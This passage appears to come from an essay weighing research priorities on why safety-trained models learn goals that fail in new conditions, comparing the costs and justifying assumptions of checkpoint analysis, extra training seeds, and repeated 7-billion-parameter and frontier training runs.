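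Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) likens frontier AI development to alchemy. The first aim of the accompanying call for proposals includes explaining why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail in new conditions. That covers the question of control through data, but also much else.

Few people work on the subject. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the whole category, and convergence and control are only part of it. Some are moving to larger models. In January 2026, Timaeus was recruiting engineers to scale its experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters.

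### Cheap work and expensive work

The question's priority depends heavily on which part researchers would study, because the work ranges from a few weeks of analysis to repeated frontier training runs.

| Work | Assumptions that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Looking for known circuits in existing checkpoints | Models of up to about 10 billion parameters provide some evidence about larger ones |
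| Adding seeds to studies already planned | The result might differ between runs |
| Registering predictions before a planned large run | The developer will publish the failures as well as the successes |
| Repeated runs at about 7 billion parameters | The result could change a decision worth far more than the runs |
| Repeated frontier runs | A dangerous mechanism may form only at that scale, and neither smaller models nor inspection can settle whether it has |

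The first three need only weak assumptions, and they are worth doing even for someone who accepts most of the pragmatic case. Extra seeds are especially worthwhile in fine-tuning studies, many of which use only one. If a bad outcome occurs in 20% of runs, the chance that it appears at least once is 20% with one seed and 67% with five.

The 7-billion-parameter comparison is worth running if the chance that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the value of that change, exceeds its cost. At the earlier estimate of $1.6 million, a 5% chance of changing a decision would be enough if the change were worth more than $32 million. Those figures are plausible for a developer deciding whether to rebuild the pretraining data for a frontier model, or for a funder deciding whether to back a large programme of data interventions. They are much less plausible if the developer would make the same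 changes to the data whatever the result.

The question's priority also depends on when people expect advanced AI to arrive. Google DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to work that would help if human-level AI arrived in two to five years. Experiments with existing checkpoints and extra seeds can produce results within months. A general theory of mechanism selection might take much longer, so it deserves more effort from people who expect advanced AI to arrive late or to be very different from current models.

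Repeating a frontier run is hard to justify at present. A single repeat would provide little evidence about convergence, because two runs would agree half the time even if each were equally likely to form either of two rules. If a run costs $100 million, comparing two datasets with 20 runs each would cost $4 billion. For the price of one repeat, a developer could run the 7-billion-parameter comparison about 60 times, on different behaviours and kinds of data. Those experiments would also help identify any mechanism whose odds of forming could be measured only at frontier scale.
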